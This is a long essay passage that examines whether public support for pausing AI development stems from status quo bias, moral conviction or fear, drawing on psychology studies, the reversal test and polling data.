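The aerogel experiment has not replicated. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated it with 396 people, about as many as in the original. The average rating was 1.15 among those who believed aerogel was older than they were and 1.04 among the rest. That difference is a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.10, p = 0.327) and could easily be chance. About 70 participants had already heard of aerogel and may not have believed the date. Excluding them, along with those who couldn't correctly say whether aerogel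 was older than they were, hardly changed the result (d = 0.11).

Wu's result is consistent with both no effect and the original 0.25, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.30. If the true effect were 0.25, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about three times in ten. Averaging the two results gives roughly 0.17, which may be too high because journals are more likely to publish positive findings.

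An effect of this size would probably explain only a small part of the support for a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64% of Americans supported one. Suppose that opinions about a pause follow a bell curve, and that AI's newness has shifted them toward support by as much as aerogel's supposed newness shifted ratings in the original study. Without that shift, about 54% would still support a pause. With Wu's smaller figure, about 60% would. This is only a rough guide, because AI is far more vivid than aerogel and its newness may matter more. But both of Wu's groups rated aerogel about a point above neutral on average, so people who believed it was new were at most a little less enthusiastic about it and still viewed it favorably.

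Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous*, studied something similar with a better sample. In December 2019, they gave 1,500 American adults a list of 24 technologies and social changes, from ballroom dancing to social media. People ticked the ones they had experienced while growing up and the ones they believed were contributing to the decline of today's youth. On average, they were 56% more likely to blame something they hadn't grown up with.

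That figure probably overstates the effect. It corresponds to a gap of about nine percentage points, which fell to about four when the analysis accounted for people of every background blaming some items more than others. The question was also loaded, since it began by telling people that children appeared to be in decline. Newness wasn't enough to make people worry. Only 4% blamed audio and electronic books and 8% blamed autocorrect, while 31% blamed television, which is much older than either. People seem to have had some view, right or wrong, of what each thing does to children.

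Protzko and Schooler acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational. A child whose family bought an early games console probably differed in other ways from one whose family didn't. But they did randomize the order of the questions, and the link between experience and opinion was slightly stronger among people who were asked to recall their own childhood first, perhaps because it reminded them that they had turned out all right.

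Nobody seems to have published an experiment of this kind on AI or on a pause. Protzko and Schooler's list didn't include AI, and the closest item among Smiley and Fisher's ten was the self-driving car. The aerogel study would be hard to copy exactly with ChatGPT, because few adults would believe it came out before they were born. A researcher could use an obscure machine-learning method instead, or tell some people that a limit on AI training is already law and others that it is only proposed. The second version should also include a group that reads about both options with no hint of which one exists, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students did. Without that group, it would be hard to tell whether calling one policy "existing" made it more attractive or calling the other "proposed" made it less attractive.

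Two other studies address the question indirectly and point in opposite directions. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans who were more concerned about AI were also more likely to favour the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a new technology should be held back until its safety is clearer. That principle applies to new technology in general, so the finding gives Hanson some support, although people can favour the principle for good reasons.

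In *The innovation bias*, Reis, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked people's hand movements as they chose between an ordinary option and a more innovative one, such as a car and a self-driving car. Their hands veered towards the innovative one. When the choice was between a car and a horse-drawn carriage, their hands veered towards the carriage, so they moved away from the familiar modern option both times. Hand movements don't determine how people vote, but a deep and general aversion to new things should have produced the opposite result.

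### The reversal test

Experiments can show status quo bias in a group, but not in a particular person's argument, which is what the reversal test is meant to detect. The test comes from a debate about whether to raise human intelligence by safe means. Many ethicists thought this would do more harm than good, and Bostrom and Ord responded by asking whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence instead.

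Almost nobody thinks so. But someone who believes that more intelligence would be worse and less would also be worse is claiming that people have exactly the right amount now. That would make the present level a local optimum, meaning that any small change from it makes things worse. Intelligence could have settled at many levels, and very few of them can be local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present one were. Bostrom and Ord therefore put the burden of proof on the person who opposes change in both directions. If that person can't explain why the present level is best, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

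For AI, the natural quantity to test is the speed of progress. A voter who thinks both faster and slower progress would be bad has to explain what is so good about the present speed. Nobody set it with the public's interests in mind. It depends on how much money investors put in, how many chips factories can make and how hard companies compete. Even if competition has tuned the speed, much as evolution has tuned the size of the human heart, competition favours profit, which may or may not coincide with the public good. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about evolution, which favours reproduction rather than happiness.

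A supporter of a pause doesn't have this problem, at least at first. She thinks slower AI development would be better, so she isn't defending the current speed. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children. He seems to think parents already have too much control, so his view may pass the test.

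Her opponent can then ask whether she would want progress to be slower still if it had already slowed to half its present speed, though. If she says no, she has to explain why about half speed is right. If she says yes at every speed down to zero, she wants no further progress, and the test should then be applied to how capable AI should be. Her opponent can ask whether she would like developers to withdraw today's systems and go back to those of five years ago. Someone who wanted to stop at GPT-4 in 2023, wants to stop at the much more powerful systems of 2026, and has never wanted to go back seems to think that the best level of AI is always the current one.

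She may have good answers to that too, which come below. Bostrom and Ord note that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. The test is therefore stronger evidence of bias in someone who objects to slightly better chatbots than in someone who objects to superintelligence. Clarke (2016), a philosopher, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof.

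### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version of the test. In it, a poison has entered the water supply and is slowly making everyone less intelligent. Scientists can't remove it, but they have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would say we should use it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than before. Should we poison the water again to prevent this?

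That would be absurd. Yet if we leave the water alone, we end up where we would have been if we had used the therapy on a healthy population. Anyone who is happy with that outcome has little reason to object to enhancement today. In general, the test has three steps:

1. Imagine that some outside event threatens to move the quantity one way, and ask whether it would be good to act to keep it where it is.
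2. Imagine that the outside event later comes to an end, and ask whether it would be good to undo the action.
3. If the action was good and undoing it would be bad, there is a strong case for taking the same action now, without the outside event.

The test can favour slowing AI down. Imagine that an advance in chip design is about to double the speed of progress, and a voter who is content with today's speed supports a legal limit that keeps it where it is. Ten years later, the effect of the advance has ended, and progress will drop to half of today's speed unless the limit is lifted. If the voter would keep the limit, he has a reason to want one now. The test can also favour acceleration. Suppose that governments use subsidies to offset a chip shortage, and the shortage later ends. If the voter would keep the subsidies and let AI speed up, he has a reason to want them today.

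A looser version of the test is easier to give people. They imagine that a chip shortage halved the speed of AI progress some years ago and that everyone got used to it, then say whether they would vote to restore the old speed. Their answer is most informative when compared with what they want now.

| Would slow AI from today's speed | Would restore today's speed after the shortage | What the person seems to prefer |
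|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Slower progress, whichever speed is the existing one |
| No | Yes | Today's speed, whichever speed is the existing one |
| No | No | Whatever speed exists, which suggests status quo bias |
| Yes | Yes | Whatever speed doesn't exist, or the person hasn't thought about it |

A consistent supporter of a pause would answer yes and then no. So would someone who simply dreads a world full of AI, because slower progress delays that world in both cases. The chip shortage test can therefore detect an attachment to the present speed of progress, but not to the present world, which is the attachment Hanson has in mind.

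A better thought experiment is one in which highly capable AI has been running for thirty years, people have grown up with it, and experts think a catastrophe in the coming years is as likely as they now think it would be if such AI were built today. If a supporter of a pause is worried about the danger, she should want to vote to switch the AI off, unless doing so would do great harm. If she would still leave it running, familiarity seems to matter more to her than the danger does.

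### Answers that pass the test

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet the burden of proof, for example by pointing to transition costs. The United States might be right to keep its own units of measurement even though the metric system is better, because switching would be so expensive. Similarly, withdrawing today's AI models would disrupt everyone who relies on them, so someone can reasonably oppose developing new models without wanting to withdraw existing ones. Society may also need time to adapt its schools, laws and jobs to more powerful AI, as one of the signers who talked to Struckman and Kupiec argued.

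But Bostrom and Ord warn that people easily exaggerate transition costs, which come once, whereas the benefits of an improvement can last for ever. Such costs can therefore justify moving to a better world more slowly, but can hardly justify never moving to it.

Risk is a second answer. Even if the present state isn't the best one, it may be sensible to stay put when a change offers a small gain but risks a huge loss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on this answer. It argues that researchers can't reliably predict when AI will acquire dangerous abilities, so governments should set conservative limits rather than risk overshooting. This explains why someone in any year might want to stop at the current level, since existing systems haven't killed everyone, the next ones might, and the danger comes only from making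 AI more capable.

Bostrom and Ord point out that an uncertain change can turn out much better than expected as well as much worse, so uncertainty favours the existing state only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could have listed some dangers but could not have foreseen music, medicine or jokes. A new ability can also reduce other risks, as AI might if it helped to stop a pandemic.

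The third answer is that waiting gives people time to learn. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. The following example illustrates it with invented numbers.

Suppose building a powerful AI system is worth 100 if it goes well and −900 if it ends in disaster. A pause subtracts 5 because it delays the benefits. In half of the cases that would have ended in disaster, researchers discover the danger during the pause and nobody builds the system, so the result is worth 0 instead of −900.

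If the risk of disaster is 10%, building now is worth 90% of 100 minus 10% of 900, or 0. With a pause, success still contributes 90, but the chance of disaster falls to 5%, so the expected loss is only 45. Subtracting 5 for the delay leaves 40, so pausing is much better.

If the risk is instead 0.5%, building now is worth 99.5 minus 4.5, or 95. Pausing is worth 99.5 minus 2.25 minus 5, or 92.25, so the same person with the same values should build. The two choices are equally good when the risk is about 1.1%.

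A preference for waiting is therefore not a bias in itself. Someone who would pause at a 10% risk and build at 0.5% is weighing danger against delay, though an opponent who puts the risk at 0.5% may think she is just afraid of the future. Wanting a pause at 0.5% would not prove bias either. Someone who counts all the generations who would never be born might put the loss from a disaster at 9,000 instead of 900, and pausing at that risk would then be better by 17.5.

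The example also depends on how much people learn while they wait. If researchers caught only one disaster in twenty during the pause, pausing at a 10% risk would be worth −0.5, slightly worse than building at once. Hanson thinks people learn about AI mostly by using it, so he would expect researchers to catch few disasters during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model around the same uncertainty and notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

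In Gan's model, each step to a more powerful AI system carries some risk, and so does each month that an existing system runs. Slower progress spreads the same steps over more months, so the total risk rises if researchers learn nothing in the meantime, but it can fall sharply if they learn a good deal. In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure taken from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. If a company spends some months using all its computing power for safety research before resuming development, the chance falls to 8%, even when that research is only just productive enough to keep the monthly risk under a fixed limit. The company's customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI over five years.

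Gan's model also suggests an answer to whether slowing down further would always be better. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up. A supporter of a pause could argue that a delay of up to a year improves safety, but that a longer one lets somebody less careful take the lead. That would be a reason to prefer one particular speed, which is what Bostrom and Ord asked for.

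In a later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today, all of whom will die of something if medicine doesn't improve, and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In terms of the invented example, he thinks a long delay would lose far more than 5. If it lost 50, pausing at a 10% risk would be worth −5, and building now would be better.

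Yet even on these assumptions, the best course in many cases is to develop human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom also cautions, in an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he has left out other important considerations, including how to minimize existential risk, which many supporters of a pause care about most.

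### Which option is the status quo?

Status quo bias could favour either a pause or continued development, because "status quo" has two meanings, which Bostrom and Ord distinguish. It can mean the present value of something, such as how capable AI is today, or what will happen if nobody intervenes. For human intelligence the two usually coincide, since people's brains stay much the same if we leave them alone. For AI they differ, because companies will go on building more powerful systems if nobody intervenes. A pause would therefore preserve AI's current capabilities but interrupt its current rate of progress.

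People used to seeing better models every few months may regard the next one as normal. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes how even people who worried that AI might cause extinction had long dismissed slowing it down. Many may have thought a slowdown was impossible, but some may have taken rapid progress for granted.

The polls are similarly ambiguous. Pollsters usually present a pause as a new proposal and continued development as the existing policy. If status quo bias makes people favor the policy already in force, it lowers support for a pause, and support without the bias would be higher than the polls suggest. But the bias raises support if it makes people favor whichever policy would keep the world more like it is today.

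If governments did impose a pause, the two meanings of "status quo" would coincide again. AI would stay as it was, and resuming development would take a deliberate decision. After a few years, people who had once been indifferent might be reluctant to end the pause simply because it was already in place. That possibility is a better reason to worry about status quo bias than anything psychologists have yet found about why people want a pause. It is also a reason to write an end date, or clear conditions for lifting the pause, into the law from the start.

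## Moral conviction and indifference to consequences

Some people may oppose AI simply because they think it is wrong, without fearing change or weighing AI's dangers against its benefits. Psychologists call this kind of attitude a moral conviction. Someone who refuses to sell her vote, for example, would probably still refuse if the buyer doubled his offer or backed the better candidate. If many supporters of a pause feel that way about AI, their support will depend little on how large the danger is, which Hanson's explanation also predicts.

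### How psychologists measured it

The main evidence comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologists Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues. In the first of its four studies, they analysed almost 70,000 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used moral language about as much as headlines about genetically modified (GM) organisms and vaccines. In another version of the paper, they also report that moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. But headlines show how journalists write, and a journalist can use moral language about a specific harm, such as a hiring program that rejects women.

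The second study, which had two parts, and the third were surveys of representative samples of Americans, who gave their views on several uses of AI, among them art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed any given use. The psychologists looked for three signs of moral conviction in these opponents, using an approach from earlier research on GM food:

- *Consequence insensitivity.* Would they still oppose this use however much good it did and however little harm?
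- *Quantity insensitivity.* Is a little of it as wrong as a lot?
- *Universalism.* Would it be wrong even where people accept it?

Most opponents showed all three signs. Results varied more in the first version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, in which most opponents disregarded the risks and benefits of AI art, companions and legal tools, but not of chatbots.

People who moralized AI art more than others did also tended to moralize the other uses more, and a single underlying factor described the answers best. The paper interprets this as a sign of a general moral feeling about AI, as opposed to a separate judgement about the risks and benefits of each use. That may be right, but someone who believes that AI companies built their products on stolen work also has one good reason to oppose every use. The paper's first version went further and suggested that moral attitudes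 come first and people find their reasons later, but a pattern in survey answers can't show which came first.

For the fourth study, the psychologists invited some of the same people back 75 or 573 days later and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. They gave up a benefit by avoiding it, so they probably meant what they had said in the survey. We can't tell from this why they avoided it, since someone who merely doubts that AI grades fairly would do the same. People who refuse to use AI also don't necessarily want to stop others from using it.

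### Fixed conclusions and changing reasons

Inzlicht describes a colleague who won't use AI because it uses too much water. When told that the water use is small, the colleague objects that AI makes things up. When told that AI has become much more accurate, he says the struggle of doing the work is the point. Inzlicht thinks people like this are rationalizing a gut feeling. If Inzlicht is right, they fit the prediction that supporters' reasons will vary while their conclusion stays the same.

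The working paper is the best evidence so far for that prediction, at least for opposition to using AI. People who moralized AI typically gave practical reasons for opposing it. Yet most opponents said that good practical results wouldn't change their minds. If both are true of the same people, their practical reasons can't fully explain their opposition. Polls that only rank people's worries can't reveal this kind of mismatch, because pollsters don't ask whether people would still be opposed if a worry went away.

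The evidence would be stronger if the psychologists had answered people's objections one at a time and recorded what they said next. Even then, someone who moves on to a new reason isn't always rationalizing. Facts about water and accuracy don't refute the colleague's last reason, which is close to something Inzlicht argues himself. According to the Decoding the Gurus podcast episode *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht* (2026), he co-wrote "Against Frictionless AI", which argues that AI may take away the effort that makes thinking and writing worthwhile. The colleague may have believed this all along and mentioned water first because it was easier to explain, as the Extinction Rebellion volunteer did when a passer-by questioned her in London.

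Moral conviction is also a different motive from fear of change. Someone who objects to AI only because it is unfamiliar should object less in a country where everyone is used to it, but most opponents in these surveys thought it would be wrong there too. But this may not help the case for a pause much. Hanson's argument applies to any motive that doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, including a conviction that no proof of safety could change. If that conviction is why people support a pause, the number of supporters is still weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

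### Opposing a use of AI and wanting a pause

None of these surveys covered whether companies should stop training more powerful systems. Someone who enjoys AI pictures might still want a pause because she thinks the next generation of models could escape human control, while an illustrator might think AI pictures are wrong but have no opinion about what OpenAI trains next.

Opponents were also a minority of participants for every use of AI in the study. If just over half of them were insensitive to consequences, that group made up about 3% of the sample for the least opposed use and 22% for the most opposed. Even if every opponent was insensitive, the group would be at most 44% of the sample for any use, whereas more than 60% of Americans support a pause in most polls. Moral conviction about everyday uses of AI therefore can't explain all of that support, and may explain very little.

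The closest comparison is with the 30% of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's poll who said developers should never build superhuman AI. Some of them presumably hold this view as a moral conviction, but nobody has asked them the questions that Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues used.

### How much risks and benefits explain

Other researchers have found that opinions about AI closely follow its perceived risks and benefits. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,100 Germans short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards". Each participant rated 15 of the 71 statements on six-point scales from low-risk to high-risk, useful to useless, and positive to negative. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in how positively people rated the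 statements. Benefit (standardised weight 0.71) mattered more than risk (−0.50).

The 96.4% is about differences between statements, not between people, so it leaves room for moral conviction. Risks and benefits could explain why people prefer one use of AI to another, and moral conviction could explain why some people reject nearly all of them. Similarly, a teacher who finds that the longest questions in an exam get the lowest marks has learned why some questions are hard, but not why some pupils do better than others. The figure is high partly because "useful" and "positive" mean almost the same thing.

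Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 American adults about a wider range of qualities. Each participant saw 12 of 100 ways of using or treating AI and, for each one, ticked any of five qualities they thought applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and likely to make people less accountable. They then rated how acceptable it was, from 1 to 7. Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest average rating, 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant had the highest, 6.01.

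The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation between actions, and risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. So risk and benefit account for most of the variation, but people can think a use of AI is safe and helpful and still reject it as dishonest.

People who dislike a use might also tick every bad quality on the list, which would make the qualities look more important than they are. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues calculated the ratings separately for people who found an action acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, then averaged the two so that both groups counted equally. The qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation, so they can't just be a by-product of dislike.

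The results for unnaturalness give Hanson some support, because calling something unnatural doesn't identify a harm. Among uses of AI by organisations, the model predicts that a use everybody calls unnatural will score 2.6 points lower than an otherwise similar use that nobody calls unnatural, compared with 1.6 points for risk. People who had experience of a particular use also tended to find it less unnatural and more acceptable. Familiarity may have made them more accepting, but people also avoid things they already object to.

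Two studies that compare people rather than uses of AI found that perceived risk matters. In the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed, it was the strongest predictor of support for slowing or banning AI. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) reports five survey experiments in which political conservatives were more averse to AI because they saw it as riskier. Bullock and colleagues' result should count for more here than that of Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues, because it is about policies close to a pause, while theirs is about using AI.

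Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations to test whether better AI would change people's minds. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, people accepted automation in about 30% of occupations today, but in 58% when they imagined AI that was better and cheaper than a human worker. So a good deal of the resistance was to AI that doesn't work well enough yet. Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) concludes that people resist because they doubt automation is feasible, rather than because they object ethically to devaluing human labour.

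People still rejected automation in 42% of occupations when the AI was better and cheaper. Friis and Riley distinguish objections based on performance, which fade as the technology improves, from objections based on principle, which don't, according to the abstract reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). But some practical objections don't fade either, because a worker who is afraid of losing her job has more reason to worry when the AI is better and cheaper than she is.

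### Is principled opposition unreasoned?

When a survey asks people to imagine that AI is safe and beneficial, those who distrust AI companies may not accept the premise. If they still oppose AI, they will seem indifferent to consequences even if they aren't. Similarly, a father would probably refuse to let his daughter ride with a driver who had just drunk a bottle of wine, even if a pollster asked him to suppose it was proved safe. He cares a great deal about the consequences but doesn't believe the ride would be safe. Researchers could ask opponents of AI whether they had managed to imagine a safe version, and analyze the answers of those who had separately.

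Other people may accept the premise and have a reason that doesn't depend on outcomes, such as consent. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, points out that letting someone use your car for an errand doesn't give them permission for every journey. If they took it somewhere else without asking, you would have a complaint even if they returned it undamaged with a full tank. The artist who carried a flag through London could make the same complaint about companies that used artists' work without asking, however useful the result.

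Another reason is dignity. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) traces some of the anger about AI to machines that in effect hire employees, sentence criminals and approve loans without understanding fairness, and more of it to people who blame the program to avoid feeling guilty. Making the program more accurate would not solve either problem.

However, agreeing with a moral statement doesn't show that someone is reasoning from principle. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, asked people whether they agreed that humans should always keep control of life-and-death decisions, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. Someone could agree with all three because she expects such weapons to kill civilians by mistake. The paper notes that studying opposition that depends on outcomes would require varying outcomes,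 such as civilian harm, in the questions.

The most important principled argument for a pause is an objection to unaccountable power. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its 2023 letter that decisions such as whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". That objection would stand even if the leaders decided well, just as residents could object to a mayor who cancelled elections but governed well. In the next sentence, the institute turns to consequences, saying that developers should wait until they are confident that the effects will be positive.

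The superintelligence statement combines the two concerns in the same way, because its two conditions are scientific consensus on safety and public support. A signer who takes both conditions seriously would say that proof of safety alone wouldn't change her mind. A survey might then classify her as insensitive to consequences, although she has said she would change her mind if both conditions were met.

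People can also adopt a firm rule because of its consequences. *What Deontological Bars?* gives the example of assassinating elected leaders. Somebody will always think a leader's policies are bad enough to justify it, so a country that left the decision to individual judgement would face constant attempts. A rule that nobody may break works better, even if breaking it would occasionally do some good. A supporter of a pause could argue that among several competing AI companies, one will usually be confident that its own system is safe, so governments should prohibit superintelligence without considering exceptions. She would refuse even a promising exception, and her refusal would be well reasoned.

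So a view can be insensitive to consequences and still be reasoned. But most of the people in the surveys who moralized AI gave practical reasons, which suggests that few of them had a worked-out principle about consent or accountability in mind. Some may have had one and not mentioned it because they expected practical complaints to be taken more seriously. A fairly easy test would be to ask people who oppose AI art because companies used artists' work without permission whether they would accept a program trained only on pictures that artists had licensed and been paid for. If they wouldn't, consent isn't their main reason.

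### Inzlicht's argument against moralizing

Inzlicht thinks people should moralize as little as possible, and that when they do, they should stay open to evidence about how much good or harm something does. He accepts that some fixed principles are necessary but thinks they easily mislead people. His example is homosexuality, which majorities in many populations have considered an abomination. That belief doesn't rest on a claim about harm, so evidence that homosexuality harms nobody can't refute it.

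In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), he calls AI "normal technology" despite "all the hype and doom". If he is right, much of the moral alarm is out of proportion. People who think AI could kill everyone would say that whether AI is normal technology is the point in dispute.

But in his example, refusing to calculate also protects the woman who won't sell her vote, since a clever buyer could always find an argument that this sale would do more good than harm. AI companies have the money to produce many such arguments. A person who reconsiders her principles whenever someone presents new benefits may end up believing whatever the best-funded side wants.

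One reader suggested, in response to the research, that people moralize because nobody listens to them otherwise. When the Pope raised moral concerns about AI, the reader said, one commentator dismissed the Vatican as provincial and an economist treated the intervention as a bid for status. Another reader pointed out that the studies don't show that it is harder to bring critics into a discussion than to persuade companies to act responsibly. The objection is fair because all the participants were members of the public.

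Oldemburgo de Mello is less opposed to moralizing than Inzlicht is. She doesn't want critics to give up their convictions, and she recognises that they have little power while the companies have money and lobbyists. But she wants critics to stay in the discussion and get their facts right, because companies and policymakers can easily ignore inaccurate complaints. In a later essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), she grants that opposing AI on principle could be reasonable and asks whether it is, given what we know about AI. The answer depends partly on facts, even when the principle doesn't. For example, someone who objects that companies took artists' work without permission needs to know whether the companies had permission, but not how useful the resulting program is.

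## Fear and the assessment of risk

Fear is usually about consequences, which a moral conviction can ignore. Many psychologists think that fear begins with a judgement. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) describes this view, in which people become afraid when they decide that something threatens what matters to them and that they may be unable to cope with it. A driver whose brakes fail on a hill is frightened because she has correctly worked out what is about to happen, so her fear is a result of assessing the risk rather than a substitute for it.

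Other fears come from hasty or mistaken judgements, and a frightened person may then reason badly about what to do. Fear is also a poor guide to how dangerous someone thinks a thing is, since it depends on whether they expect to cope. Two engineers could both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, but the one who thinks her team can prevent it might be much less afraid. So to support Hanson's charge, critics have to show more than that people who want a pause are afraid. They have to show that these people are afraid of the wrong thing, or that they would be afraid whatever the evidence.

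### What supporters are afraid of

Laiba Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer who cries a few times a week about the world ending, fears a specific harm, which is that AI could soon kill everyone. Good evidence that developers could control AI should therefore comfort her.

General anxiety has no such clear object. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer heard it from marchers in London, who felt a loss of control that she found hard to name. But a vague worry can also rest on evidence. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, writes in a comment accompanying the AI company employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, that the speed of AI progress has surprised her "again and again", however often she updates her predictions. Someone whose forecasts keep failing in the same direction has reason to be uneasy about what comes next, even if she can't say what it will be. The petition doesn't ask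 for a pause, but someone who supports one could reason the same way.

Hardly anyone gives fear of change as their own reason for supporting a pause, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a retired man signs a petition for a pause because he doesn't want his town and his grandchildren's working lives to become unrecognisable. He would still sign if you persuaded him that AI would kill nobody and make his grandchildren rich. He may be right to value the life he knows, but his signature isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

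Polls rarely separate these supporters. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% said AI was "good enough" and that its development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. Rehman and the retired man could both have chosen the pause, one because of the risks and the other because AI is already good enough.

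In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. At least 15% of respondents therefore saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on many qualities, such as whether the victims had a choice and whether scientists understood the danger. Two broad scales, dread and unfamiliarity, summarized most of the answers. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many at once, and high on unfamiliarity if it is new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Dread predicted laypeople's judgments of risk better than unfamiliarity did, whereas experts' ratings mostly followed the number of deaths per year. In one comparison of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters ranked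 nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

Brauner and colleagues and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) both applied Slovic's general approach to AI, but focused on perceived risk, benefit and overall value. AI's position on the scales of dread and unfamiliarity is therefore still a guess, and it probably depends on which kind of AI people have in mind. A takeover by superintelligence would presumably score near the top of both scales, while a chatbot that invents a reference would cause very little dread.

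Slovic's finding partly supports Hanson. If people judge a hazard to be riskier partly because it is unfamiliar, some of the alarm about AI may come from its newness and would have arisen even if AI were harmless. But newness is also relevant to danger, since a new technology has no long safety record.

People who dread AI because it might kill everyone aren't simply making a mistake, since they are paying attention to a possibility that a count of past deaths would miss. Deaths per year are a good measure of the risk from ladders and motorcycles, which hurt people at a steady rate, but a bad measure of the risk from something that has never happened and could happen only once.

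People can also worry too little. *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015) notes that the public often underestimates risks that seem familiar and cause little dread. For example, someone who worries about superintelligence may give no thought to the software that runs the local power grid.

### How feelings distort both sides

In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Slovic reported that the more useful people thought a technology was, the safer they tended to think it was. Actual risk and benefit often rise together, because people rarely put up with a dangerous technology unless it is useful. The usual explanation for their finding is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their general feeling about it.

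Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues published the main experiments in 2000. They gave people short texts about technologies such as nuclear power. Each text described only the benefits or only the risks, presenting them as either high or low. Many readers also changed their minds about whichever one their text left out. For example, people who had read that nuclear power was very beneficial tended to judge it less risky.

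In another of the experiments, people who had to answer quickly linked high benefit with low risk more strongly than people who could take their time. If the link came from careful inference, such as reasoning that engineers who deliver large benefits are also competent at safety, time pressure should have weakened it, so feelings are the more likely cause.

The same shortcut can mislead enthusiasts. Just as an illustrator who hates AI pictures may overestimate the chance of an AI takeover, a programmer who loves his coding assistant may underestimate it. How well the assistant writes code has little to do with whether a far more capable system would stay under control. If anything, greater ability should raise his estimates of both the benefits and the danger.

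AI researchers view the technology much more favorably than the public does. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 of them in the summer of 2024. Of these, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey from 2023. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The researchers may know more about the benefits, or they may favor AI because they work on it.

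They seem to recognize the harms despite their enthusiasm. They and the British public picked the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe an earlier survey in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share of the public (21%). People who see both can't be basing their estimates directly on a general like or dislike of AI.

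### When fear fits the danger

Some philosophers argue that an emotion can fit the facts or fail to, as a belief can be true or false. Fear fits when the thing feared really is dangerous. People often can't be certain of that, so it is more reasonable to expect their fear to rise and fall with the evidence. A woman waiting for a biopsy result might well become more frightened if the hospital asks her to come in the same day. If the lump turns out to be harmless and she is still sure a year later that she is dying, her fear no longer fits the evidence, even if it is easy to sympathise with.

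Some of the most worried people in the industry distinguish between more and less dangerous systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, believes that future AI could kill everyone but calls the risk from present models "low", according to Common Dreams. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A general aversion to a world full of AI would not explain why Hubinger is fairly relaxed about the models that millions of people already use.

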